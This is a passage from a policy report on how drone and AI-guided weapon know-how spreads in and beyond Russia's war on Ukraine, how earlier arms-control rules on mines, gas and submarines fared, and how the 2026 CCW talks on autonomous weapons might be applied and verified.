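In the Sahel, the evidence of Ukrainian involvement is stronger but has less to do with drones. In July 2024 Tuareg-led rebels in northern Mali ambushed government troops and Russian mercenaries near Tinzaouaten. A spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence said that the rebels had received the information they needed. Mali and Niger broke off relations with Ukraine, whose foreign ministry denied any role in the attack. The spokesman's statement is good evidence that the rebels received intelligence, because he didn't have to make it, though he may have exaggerated his agency's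 part. It doesn't show that Ukraine trained drone crews, and neither do later drone attacks in Mali, because anyone can study the tactics in the thousands of combat videos online.

These reports concern drones that people fly by remote control, and none is evidence that a cartel or a rebel movement has AI-guided ones. Guidance software would make such groups more dangerous because it could cut the training they need from weeks or months to a day or less. Once these groups can get guided drones, denying them instructors will help much less, and preventing theft and illegal sales will matter more.

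Even a few veterans could cause harm by selling their knowledge. If 50,000 people have flown drones in the war and one in 1,000 becomes an instructor for criminals, those 50 instructors, each teaching ten students per five-week course, could train about 5,000 pilots a year. Ukraine could check foreign volunteers with their home countries before teaching them to fly, though this is difficult if the government is hostile or the volunteer's papers are false. It could also help its own pilots find civilian work after the war. Ukraine could do both without treating every veteran as a suspect, which would be unfair and would make most of them less willing to cooperate.

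Stockpiles are easier to control than people. If units lost track of one drone for every 1,000 strikes, about 200 would disappear in a month as busy as June 2026. Detonators and explosives should be in separate, guarded stores wherever the fighting allows. Makers could also design guidance software to stop working unless the unit renews it every month, which would disable the guidance on stolen drones. The renewal period would have to be long enough for a brigade cut off from its headquarters to keep using its drones.

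### What Russia and its allies exchange

Iran supplied Russia with Shahed-136 attack drones in 2022 and then helped it make them. Russia was assembling its own version, the Geran-2, within about a year. Iran also provided the complete design, whereas a buyer of smuggled chips still has to design a weapon around them.

Russia then improved the drone. In June 2025 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronics expert also known as Serhii Flesh, published photographs of a downed Shahed. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) describes it as an Iranian-made drone with a Russian radio link and a vision module built around an American Jetson computer. Operators could steer it by hand from up to 150 kilometres away, so the module isn't proof that the drone chose its own target. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine reports that Russia has also begun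 fitting Geran-2s with sensors that let them home in on radars.

It is less clear what Iran has received in return. Russia could easily share its improvements and what it has learned from launching thousands of these drones at modern air defences. But the wreck that Beskrestnov photographed was an Iranian drone used by Russia, so the Russian technology in it doesn't prove that Iran's own forces have the same equipment.

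North Korea gained experience by sending thousands of troops to fight in Russia's Kursk region from late 2024, which both governments acknowledged the following April. South Korean intelligence estimated in January 2025 that 300 had died and 2,700 were wounded, partly because they did not know how to deal with drones. The survivors can now teach others. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said in June 2025 that Russia had also agreed to help North Korea make Shahed-type drones. His claim is less certain than the presence of the troops because it comes from Russia's enemy. In March 2025, North Korean state media described a test of attack drones with AI, but they have good reason to exaggerate, and the announcement doesn't show that any AI came from Russia.

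Combat data may be the most valuable thing North Korea received. Ukrainian sources told Reuters in early 2025 that North Korean missiles fired by Russia used to miss by one to three kilometres but were now landing within 50 to 100 metres of their targets. If the figures are right, a few months of use in war helped correct faults that years of tests at home had not. The same could happen with recognition software, which improves when engineers see the cases it got wrong.

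### Whether cheap parts make control hopeless

Sceptics argue that nobody can control AI weapons because the parts are so cheap and common. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) makes the milder point that resale markets show how hard it is to deny technology to adversaries. The sceptics are largely right about the chips, because a state that needs a few thousand modules and can pay several times the normal price will probably get them.

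But a chip is only one of the things that spread, and the others need different controls.

| Route | What it transfers | How fast | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers | Hardware | Perhaps eight months or less from factory to weapon | Checks on bulk orders |
| Captured weapons | Hardware, plus any software the enemy can read | Weeks | Encryption and tamper response |
| Trained people | Skill and tactics | Five weeks for a basic course | Checks on volunteers, work for veterans |
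| Allied states | Designs, production methods and combat data | About a year for the Shahed | Sanctions on the parts they still import |

A cheap part can also be very hard to copy. The price of an American proximity fuze fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945, yet Germany never fielded one. The hard part was building a radio that could survive being fired from a gun. Much of the difficulty in making an AI weapon is collecting combat footage, labelling it and finding out where the software fails. Ukraine has spent years on this work, and a cartel can't get the results by buying electronic components.

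Germany would have needed factories to make use of a captured fuze, but anyone who obtains a readable recognition model can copy it thousands of times for almost nothing. Ukraine should therefore put more effort into protecting trained models than into keeping drone parts secret. A leaked model would still become less useful as armies changed their vehicles and camouflage, unless whoever had it could also get new footage.

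Controls can also be worthwhile without stopping everyone. Russia has a large intelligence service and hundreds of suppliers, so a check on bulk orders may delay it by only a few weeks. A criminal group has fewer contacts and engineers, and the same check might lead it to keep using piloted drones. Transfers between allies are the hardest to slow, because the governments that would have to enforce the rules are the ones sharing the weapons. Sanctions can still make the foreign parts those governments need more expensive, but they can't undo what North Korean soldiers learned in Kursk.

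## How earlier wars turned new weapons into rules

Export controls affect who gets a weapon, but not how an army uses it. A limit on use has to bind both sides, and it matters most when breaking it would bring a military advantage. Governments have written such limits for sea mines, poison gas, submarines and anti-personnel mines, each time after armed forces had used the weapon on a large scale.

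### Sea mines

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, whereas a controlled mine explodes only when someone fires it. A contact mine keeps friendly ships out of an area as well as enemy ones, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* (1925) explains. It has no software and hardly selects anything, but it is the closest precedent for an autonomous weapon because it strikes ships that no person chose.

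Russia and Japan laid thousands of naval mines in their war of 1904–05, because mines were cheap and could sink the most expensive ships afloat. Japan started the war with six battleships and, according to 20th Century Wars' *May 15, 1904*, lost two of them to Russian mines on 15 May 1904.

The two navies anchored some 3,000 to 5,000 mines around the Russian base at Port Arthur, in northern China. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906), a letter with a navy memorandum attached, reports that the chains rusted or wore through, especially in winter storms. If a chain broke near the mine, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout might see it. If it broke near the seabed, the weight of the chain held the mine just under the surface. Drifting mines sank at least 19 ships, 12 of them from neutral countries. At least three of the 19 sank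 in 1906, after the war had ended. China told the peace conference at The Hague that hundreds of its fishermen and sailors had died, according to The Press's *The Peace Conference* (1907).

The American navy opposed a complete ban on mines because it relied on them to defend its own harbours. But Truman Newberry, the acting navy secretary, did not accept emergency as an excuse, even for a fleet that fled into a bay and had to mine the channel in a hurry with whatever mines it had on board. He said that a country at war had no right to make itself safer by endangering neutrals who could not protect themselves, and that it should build a better mine. He added that making the guilty country pay would not solve the problem, because nobody could prove whose mine had sunk a particular ship.

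The conference adopted its convention on mines, Hague VIII, in October 1907, less than four years after the war began. In the text published by the U.S. State Department, an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, and an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose. The convention thus allows weapons whose targets nobody chooses, but limits how long and how far they stay dangerous. In a current of two knots, a mine that disarms itself after an hour drifts less than four kilometres while live, whereas one that stays live for a month could drift more than 2,600.

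Other parts of the convention were much weaker. Britain had failed to persuade Germany and Russia to give up mines altogether, according to the Naval Submarine League. The convention forbade mining an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, so a navy could still do it by claiming a second purpose. States with older mines had to convert them as soon as possible, but the convention set no deadline. It also applied only if every country fighting in the war had joined it.

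Russia never joined Hague VIII, the 1907 convention on naval mines. The convention applied only if every belligerent was a party, so it did not formally apply in the First World War. A German ship laid mines in the open North Sea within a day of Britain's entry into the war. Britain declared the whole North Sea a war zone in November 1914, and in 1918 American and British ships laid about 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway.

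The rule on loose mines still has some influence. Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, argues that it reflects principles that bind every state, and finds that several military manuals apply it to modern mines that react to a ship's magnetism or sound. Russia is not a party to the treaty, and Ukraine's own status is unclear. Since 2022, drifting mines have again endangered neutral ships, now in the Black Sea. One allegedly sank the Estonian cargo ship Helt off Odesa in March 2022, and explosions damaged at least three neutral merchant ships in autumn 2023. Each side blames the other. Plotnikov writes that no Ukrainian mine has hit a merchant ship in Ukrainian waters, but this seems inconsistent with his point that nobody can reliably tell whose mines these were.

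He also imagines a naval drone anchored near an enemy port, using AI to wait for a particular kind of warship. It would still be waiting after the war. The closest thing to a duty to remove it is the article of Hague VIII that requires each country to clear its own mines.

### Poison gas

Germany released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915, hoping to break the trench deadlock. An 1899 declaration already banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gas, but Germany released the chlorine from cylinders and argued that this was allowed. Britain and France soon used gas too. By a common estimate, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war and injured more than a million.

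The Geneva Protocol of 1925, signed ten years after the first large gas attacks of the First World War, bans the use of gas and germ weapons in war but lets states make and store them. Many governments joined on condition that they could still retaliate with gas if an enemy used it, so between those states the protocol was largely a promise not to use gas first.

Italy broke the 1925 Geneva Protocol within eleven years by using mustard gas in Ethiopia, although both countries were parties. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas.

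Armies with huge stocks of gas hardly used it on Europe's battlefields between 1939 and 1945, even as Germany murdered more than two million people with gas in its camps. Respect for the law only partly explains this restraint. In 1940 British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on their own beaches if German troops landed. Germany later had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers believed the Allies probably had them too.

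Iraq started its war with Iran, but from 1982 it was defending itself against a more populous country whose infantry attacked in waves. In that respect, it is the gas case most like Ukraine's. From 1983 Iraq used mustard gas and then nerve agents to stop the infantry. Both states had joined the protocol. UN investigators confirmed the gas attacks, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions on Iraq for them, and in March 1988 Iraqi gas killed up to 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja.

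The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 closed the largest gap by banning production and storage as well as use, and inspectors check that members comply. In 2023, its members finished destroying the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria used chlorine and sarin after joining. The convention also bans tear gas as a method of warfare, and its inspectors have found it in samples from Ukrainian trenches. Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping it from drones, though the inspectors did not say who was responsible.

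### Submarines

Germany, under a British blockade, began sinking merchant ships without warning in 1915. That May, a German submarine torpedoed the liner Lusitania, killing nearly 1,200 people. Governments took 15 years to agree on a lasting rule, in the London naval treaty of 1930, and Germany accepted the rule under a protocol of 1936. According to Nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021), a submarine may not sink a merchant ship before putting the people on board in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or resists a search.

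A submarine has no room for a ship's crew, and it is easy to sink while it waits on the surface. Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, condensed from a report by three American naval officers who attended the Nuremberg trial, concludes that the treaty made effective submarine war against merchant shipping impossible. It follows the collapse of the rule almost week by week:

- On 4 September 1939 a submarine sank the liner Athenia, against orders, and the Germans altered its log.
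- By 24 September crews could attack at once any merchant ship that used its radio after a submarine told it to stop. The same day, Britain announced that it would arm all its merchant ships.
- On 29 October Germany allowed attacks on passenger ships under escort, and on 17 November on armed liners.
- On 24 November it declared a danger zone in which even neutral ships sailed at their own risk.

The war was then 12 weeks old. German lawyers later defended each step as a reply to a British one. They had a point about the ships, because British captains had orders to report every submarine they saw, and a ship with a gun and a radio was no longer clearly a bystander. But Germany also wanted an excuse to escape the rule. In the Bristol Channel, its submarines were allowed to torpedo neutral ships without warning if nobody would see the torpedo's wake. The submarine captains had to fake their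 logs so that mines would appear to have caused the losses.

The Allies did not keep the rule either. The United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan from its first day in the war, and its submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

That affected the case against Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines. The judges did not hold him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but they found that he had violated the 1936 protocol by ordering attacks without warning on neutral ships in the danger zones and by forbidding rescues. His lawyers had argued that rescue was too dangerous once aircraft hunted submarines. In the judgment, which the French history site PHDN reproduces, the judges answered that a commander who can't rescue the crew must let the ship go. But they did not base his ten-year sentence on these violations,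 citing a British order to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak and Admiral Chester Nimitz's testimony about the Pacific.

The judges thus upheld the rule but imposed no punishment for breaking it. Dönitz's counsel had argued, according to a transcript held by Harvard Law School, that the 1930 treaty deliberately dropped an earlier plan to prosecute offending captains because governments had concluded that criminal law could not solve the problems of naval warfare.

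### Anti-personnel mines

An army short of soldiers can use mines to hold ground, but the mines go on killing after the soldiers have left. The first modern rules on mines came in 1980, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. A stricter version followed in 1996. It still allows mines but limits how long those scattered from the air or by artillery can remain active. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Hague VIII was based on the same idea but did not set a failure rate.

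Campaigners wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, but the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decides by consensus, and the states that used mines most would not agree. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to draft a treaty outside the CCW and sign it 14 months later. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed in December 1997, and that the treaty's members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The United States, China and Russia did not join the treaty.

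Ukraine joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, in 2006. After 2022 its foreign ministry complained that Russia's mass use of mines gave Russia an "asymmetric advantage", according to Ukrinform's *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*. In July 2025 parliament voted to suspend Ukraine's participation until Russia's aggression stops completely. Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* reports 299 votes in favour. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) notes that the government introduced, passed and signed the law within days and without public consultation.

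The law relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Ukraine can fairly say that it did not foresee an invasion by a neighbour that had promised to respect its borders, but the Ottawa treaty provides for war. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use these mines, and the rule against leaving in wartime would mean little if a member could suspend the treaty instead. Russia's position had not changed either, since it was already outside the treaty when Ukraine joined. In December 2025 the other members affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Norway, Austria, Switzerland and others had lodged formal objections (Norwegian People's Aid, *States Parties Affirm*).

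Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were at peace, so they could leave with six months' notice, and they did so that December. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson writes that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines, and that the United States has dropped most of its limits on using them.

Five of the treaty's 167 members have left, all of them among the eight that had a land border with Russia, where the treaty matters most. Of the other three, Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty, and Norway and Belarus remain without reservation.

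The humanitarian effect is less clear so far. Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Half of those casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, and the departures do not explain them. The same research found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines. UN News (2025) describes signs of such use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently delivered by drones, so some of it may predate the suspension.

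### Why some rules last

Each war that put one of these rules to the test can count as a separate trial.

| Rule and war | Gain from breaking it | Could the other side do equal harm in reply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mines, First World War | High | Yes | Broken |
| Gas, Ethiopia | High against troops without masks | No | Broken |
| Gas, Europe, 1939–45 | Uncertain against troops with masks | Yes | Held |
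| Gas, Iran–Iraq War | High against poorly protected troops | Barely | Broken |
| Submarines, Second World War | High | Not against Germany | Broken |
| Anti-personnel mines, Russia's war on Ukraine | Disputed | Russia was already using them | Abandoned by most members on Russia's border |

A cynical explanation is that armies obey rules only on weapons they don't much need. This fits most of the cases in the table, but it is partly circular, because people often infer from armies not using gas that it was useless. General Omar Bradley, who commanded American ground troops in the Normandy landings, later wrote that even a little gas on Omaha Beach could have made them lose their foothold. A weapon's value also changes with circumstances, as it did for Finland, which could do without mines until Russia invaded Ukraine.

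Fear of retaliation in kind better explains the gas cases. Armies used gas against enemies who could not retaliate with it and held back against those who could. This fear also helps explain the submarine case, because Britain had few German merchant ships to sink in return. The same condition applies in the repeated game between Ukraine and Russia, where restraint lasts only if retaliation hurts. The explanation fails for sea mines in 1914, when each navy laid them even though the other could do the same.

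*The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), by the political scientist Richard Price, is mainly about stigma, and argues that people came to see gas as a different kind of weapon from shells and bullets. Stigma can affect even states outside a treaty. The United States never joined the Ottawa treaty, but by Abramson's account it had used anti-personnel mines in only one incident, in 2002, and had made no new ones. Norway has stayed in the treaty even though it borders Russia. The faked German logs suggest that rule-breakers also fear disgrace, but that fear led German captains to hide the attacks rather than stop them. It also did not keep five democracies from leaving the Ottawa treaty within three months.

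Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining in war, thought that a simple limit such as "no gas" was easier to keep than any rule about how much gas could be used and where. The submarine protocol was also explicit, yet it lasted 12 weeks because the difference between a merchant ship and a warship became unclear. A rule therefore needs a limit that the enemy can still see in battle, and an enemy looking at a drone cannot see whether a person approved its target.

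Inspection seems to matter least for bans on use, where it matters more whether anyone can trace a violation. The Geneva Protocol held in Europe without inspectors, while Syria cheated on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention even though it had them. Gas leaves sick people and chemical residue as evidence, but a drifting mine leaves a hole in a ship and no proof of who laid it. Newberry complained about this in 1906, and German submarine captains exploited it in 1940. Without flight records, an autonomous drone would be more like the mine than like gas.

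In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compares submarine warfare, gas and bombing in the Second World War. He argues that armed forces tend to do what they have organised themselves to do, regardless of the law or the enemy's behaviour. The German submarine service had trained to attack merchant shipping, while most armies had never made gas a normal part of how they fought. If he is right, Ukraine's purchasing and points schemes will influence later restraint more than its diplomats' statements will, because units are now building their routines around guided drones.

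### What four weapons cannot prove

Only one row of the table is a success, so anything peculiar to Europe between 1939 and 1945 could explain it equally well. Both sides could reply with gas, most troops had masks, many commanders remembered the trenches, and Hitler had been gassed in 1918. The rows also aren't independent, since three of them concern the same protocol.

The choice of weapons skews the result as well. These four are famous because they did great harm and because governments then wrote rules about them. A fair sample would also include weapons that governments never managed to regulate and weapons they banned early. In 1995, states banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had adopted them as standard weapons. That ban has largely held, which weakens any claim that rules can only follow a disaster.

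Calling a treaty "broken" also leaves out what it may have achieved. Hague VIII failed in 1914, but nobody knows how many more neutral ships would have sunk if mine makers had never tried to make loose mines harmless. The Ottawa treaty has lost most of its members on Russia's border, but its members destroyed 55 million mines, and an army that wants to replace them has to build new ones.

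## Rules for autonomous weapons after this war

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade. Russia and Ukraine are both among its 128 members, and either can block any decision because decisions require consensus. In November 2026, while the two were still fighting, the members met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

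### The Geneva decision

The conference ran from 16 to 21 November. According to Jurist, it gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The members did not agree to negotiate a binding protocol. They will decide only after the drafting whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Most states wanted more than that. The count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, taken halfway through the conference, included states that were only open to negotiating. If all 98 were members of the convention, they made up 77 percent of it. By the stricter count in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), 70 members, or 55 percent, backed a move to negotiations in September. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led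 a push to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way. On the last night, its members dropped the word "protocol" and settled for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and both were gone by half past three. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

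The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the position Russia had taken at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, but it asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings, and technical subgroups. China welcomed further rules and a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not ask for a binding treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an observer, wanted negotiations to begin at once and said it regretted the outcome.

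Switzerland, which presided, called the new mandate a significant step forward, while Løvold sees a process that leaves Russia and the United States with a veto. Both countries would have kept that veto under the stronger wording, because CCW negotiations also require consensus. Supporters of that wording did lose the chance of a shared commitment to write prohibitions, which they could have cited against any state that stalled in 2028.

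They could still negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as Canada did with anti-personnel mines. Singapore objected in September that a treaty without the states that build these weapons would hardly be effective. That objection is a practical one for Ukraine, because a treaty that it joined and Russia refused would bind only Ukraine.

### Where Ukraine stands

Ukraine's position is less clear than Russia's. Bot Mutiny groups it with the European and NATO states at the conference, but those states disagreed with one another. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that asked in October for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, and Britain did not join them.

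Ukraine has been willing to sign general principles. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 states at a summit in Spain, including Ukraine, signed a declaration on responsible military AI, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. The United States and China declined to sign.

Votes at the UN General Assembly are limited evidence of Ukraine's policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the five states that voted against a 2025 resolution on military AI. Ukraine did not oppose it, but the list doesn't show whether it voted in favour or abstained. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a resolution from the same session, reaffirms that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, a principle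 that a government can support without giving up any drones.

A binding treaty would be a harder test, especially since Ukraine joined the Ottawa Convention in peacetime and then tried to suspend it while under attack. Ukraine is more likely to keep a new rule that it can follow during a war, so the treaty's exact wording matters more to it than to most states.

### The text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after three years of work. The report's "elements of an instrument" are not binding, but they are the obvious starting point for the next two years.

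The definition of an autonomous weapon took longest to settle. The previous December's version of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. On the day of adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how to read the final version, according to a United Nations transcript. Under his reading, the definition covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. If people choose a category, such as armoured vehicles, and the software decides which ones to attack, the system is an autonomous weapon. The definition treats an attack differently if the people planning it or carrying it out have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation.

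The rest of the text has two tiers. The first covers weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which states already may not use. The second covers all others and requires "control and human judgment" so that attacks comply with the law, along with measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Italy understood that this control could be direct or indirect. Türkiye put on record that the wording does not require constant direct control in every phase of an attack.

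An earlier draft was much more specific. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists what its paragraph on human control contained:

- a responsible chain of command
- limits on the type of target, area, duration and number of attacks
- an assurance that only a human could change the targets or the mission
- a way to switch the weapon off

The final version kept only some of these measures. Norway regretted that it no longer required a human to authorise important changes to the targets or mission. Negotiators also removed references to predictability, reliability and traceability, and Ireland complained that they had cut the duty to review a weapon again after modifying it. That duty would matter a great deal in Ukraine, where guidance software changes often.

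Still, the wording on control was an advance. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law. A year later it accepted a text that calls control and human judgment necessary to comply with that law.

### The text applied to three weapons

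A working paper from the ICRC (2026) proposes two further rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The second would limit other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and radars, which are military however they are used. A petrol station isn't one, even if an army fills its lorries there. The table applies both versions to the weapons in this war.

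| Weapon | Autonomous under the September text? | Would that text allow it? | With the ICRC's two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone that can only follow a target its pilot has locked on to | No | Yes, under ordinary law | Same |
| Interceptor that cannot attack until an operator selects the target | No | Yes, under ordinary law | Same |
| Interceptor that attacks Shaheds without approval | Yes | Yes, with human control | Allowed |
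| Strike drone that searches for tanks | Yes | Yes, where it can comply with the law | Allowed on the same condition |
| Strike drone that searches for soldiers | Yes | Not banned as a class | Banned |
| Strike drone that searches for propane tanks | Yes | Only if the tank is a lawful target | Banned |

The first row depends on the word "capable". The chair's reading suggests that the drone counts as an autonomous weapon if its guidance module also has a mode that searches for armoured vehicles, even if the pilot never uses that mode. Manufacturers would then have good reason to sell the search mode as separate software.

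The text does not account for what can change during a long flight. Suppose an officer picks out six lorries behind a depot 200 kilometres away and launches a drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour. The lorries were a specific group at launch, but two hours later they may have left and other vehicles may have parked there. Ireland raised this problem in a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), arguing that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates. Brazil suggested tying the exception to the moment and circumstances of the attack. The understanding that the chair later recorded contains no time limit.

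An interceptor that chooses its own targets is probably covered, even though its targets carry no crew. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and someone might argue that the word excludes interceptors. But the chair's reading covers any system with the listed capabilities, and New Zealand noted that a single use might destroy only objects. A commander could exercise control by limiting when and where the battery is armed.

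The September text would allow nearly everything that humanitarian law already allows. It wouldn't have prohibited the use of the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut merely because they selected human targets, though sending them to kill everything they detected would probably have been unlawful if civilians or wounded soldiers could have been there.

Ukraine could accept the ICRC's stricter version. It would keep guidance software, interceptors and drones that hunt armoured vehicles, and pilots could still attack soldiers. It could no longer use software to attack infantry that no pilot can see. That ability has some military value, but software is most likely to make mistakes when its targets are people.

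### Whether armies set the rule first

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that armed forces, more than diplomats, shape the accepted standard of human control by developing, testing and using weapons, often long before any public debate. Over decades, for example, armies bought air defence systems that automated more of the work, and trained their crews to supervise a screen. By the time diplomats began to discuss "meaningful" human control, many officers already regarded such supervision as enough. Bode has since applied the argument to military AI in HCSS's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025).

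The September definition gives the thesis some support, because delegations were fitting the rule around existing arsenals. When they discussed its exception for specific targets, they were thinking partly of "fire-and-forget" weapons, which many armies already own.

If Bode and Huelss are right, Ukrainian practice is establishing that a person should choose a target on the ground but need not watch the final approach, and that software may attack uncrewed aircraft on its own when many arrive at once. Russian practice, if investigators are right about the drones in Zaporizhzhia, would set a much lower standard, under which a person need only choose a site and a list of objects. FIIA, a Finnish research institute, warns that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza are helping to normalise automated warfare.

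There are good reasons to think the outcome is still open. A practice that an army hides or denies can't easily become a public standard, and Kyiv has never confirmed the Bakhmut flight. Ukraine condemns the Zaporizhzhia attack, so that attack may strengthen the case for a ban. The judges at Nuremberg upheld the submarine rule after both sides had broken it, and states banned blinding lasers before any army had made them standard equipment. A practice becomes customary law only if states also accept it as lawful, and their votes and protests help show whether they do.

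Practice can also lead to more human control. Ukrainian pilots told Watling that they avoided automatic lock-on while they had video, and DevDroid left automatic fire out of its gun turrets. These cases fit Bode and Huelss's theory, which doesn't claim that practice always lowers the standard of human control, but they count against the more pessimistic conclusion that people often draw from it.

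The thesis is most convincing for interceptors and last-mile guidance, which Ukraine uses openly and few governments condemn. It is much weaker for weapons that seek out and attack people, because there is little evidence of their use and many states are trying to ban them before they become routine.

### Checking a software setting

All of these limits are hard to verify. Two drones can have the same motor, camera and computer, yet one waits for its pilot to choose a target while the other chooses for itself. An inspector who opened both would see no difference, and a technician could load the second drone's software onto the first in minutes. Inspecting the software would reveal more, but the findings would hold only until the next update. States also guard their software closely. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report required it to share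 source code or training data.

An alternative is to check how armies use the weapons, starting with limits that states declare. A state could announce that its autonomous weapons never attack people and never search for longer than 20 minutes. Outsiders can sometimes see a breach, for example if witnesses film a drone circling for an hour, but they often can't tell whether a pilot chose the person it hit. Radio recordings help, because a drone that sends and receives no signals has no pilot on a radio link. It might still have one on a fibre-optic cable, so investigators also need to examine the wreck.

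Launch records can show what happened inside the system, but the state that keeps them could alter them after a scandal. A simple cryptographic method can expose such changes. When a crew launches a drone, the crew's computer turns the record into a short code and sends only the code to a neutral body. The code reveals nothing about the mission. If an inquiry later asks for the record, the neutral body computes the code again, and any change to the record produces a different code. A matching code proves that nobody altered the record after the launch, but not that the record was true to begin with or that the crew registered every launch.

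Incident inquiries don't depend on the attacker's cooperation. Suppose investigators manage to recover and read a share r of the drones that an army launches in breach of a rule. Their chance of catching at least one in n launches is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If a laboratory can read one in every 1,000 drones launched, it has a 1 percent chance of detecting a secret trial with ten drones. After 3,000 launches the chance is 95 percent, so an army that launched 500 forbidden drones a month would probably be exposed within six months. A ban on routine use could therefore be enforced this way, though a ban on testing would be almost impossible to enforce. In the repeated game between Ukraine and Russia, six months was also the longest detection delay at which restraint was still the better choice. Encryption would reduce the share of drones that can be read, and an accused government will dismiss evidence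 from its enemy's laboratory, as Russia could with the Molniya findings. Findings from a laboratory in a third country, with technicians from both sides watching, would be harder to dismiss.

Each method covers a weakness of the others. The declared limit defines a breach, the inquiry identifies a suspicious strike, and the sealed record can show whether that strike broke the limit. Negotiators dropped traceability from the September text, so it does not support such records. Ukraine and Russia could still include them in a ceasefire agreement, because each side would want to know whether a drone that crossed the ceasefire line was ordered to do so.

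### What a ceasefire would change in Ukraine

A ceasefire wouldn't end martial law by itself, and parliament could keep renewing it while the armies faced each other. When martial law ended, the fast-track export procedure of July 2026 and some surveillance powers would lapse. The shortened route for authorising new weapons is meant for wartime, so it would presumably end too. Ukraine's limit on the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction and its suspension of the mine treaty are not tied to martial law, so they could last longer.

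The return to full trials would create a queue. The ministry codified 650 drone systems between January and late September 2026. If each needed 20 days of testing, and ten teams worked 250 days a year, testing those systems alone would take more than five years. The government should decide now which of them get a temporary extension, and prioritize testing those that choose or pursue targets.

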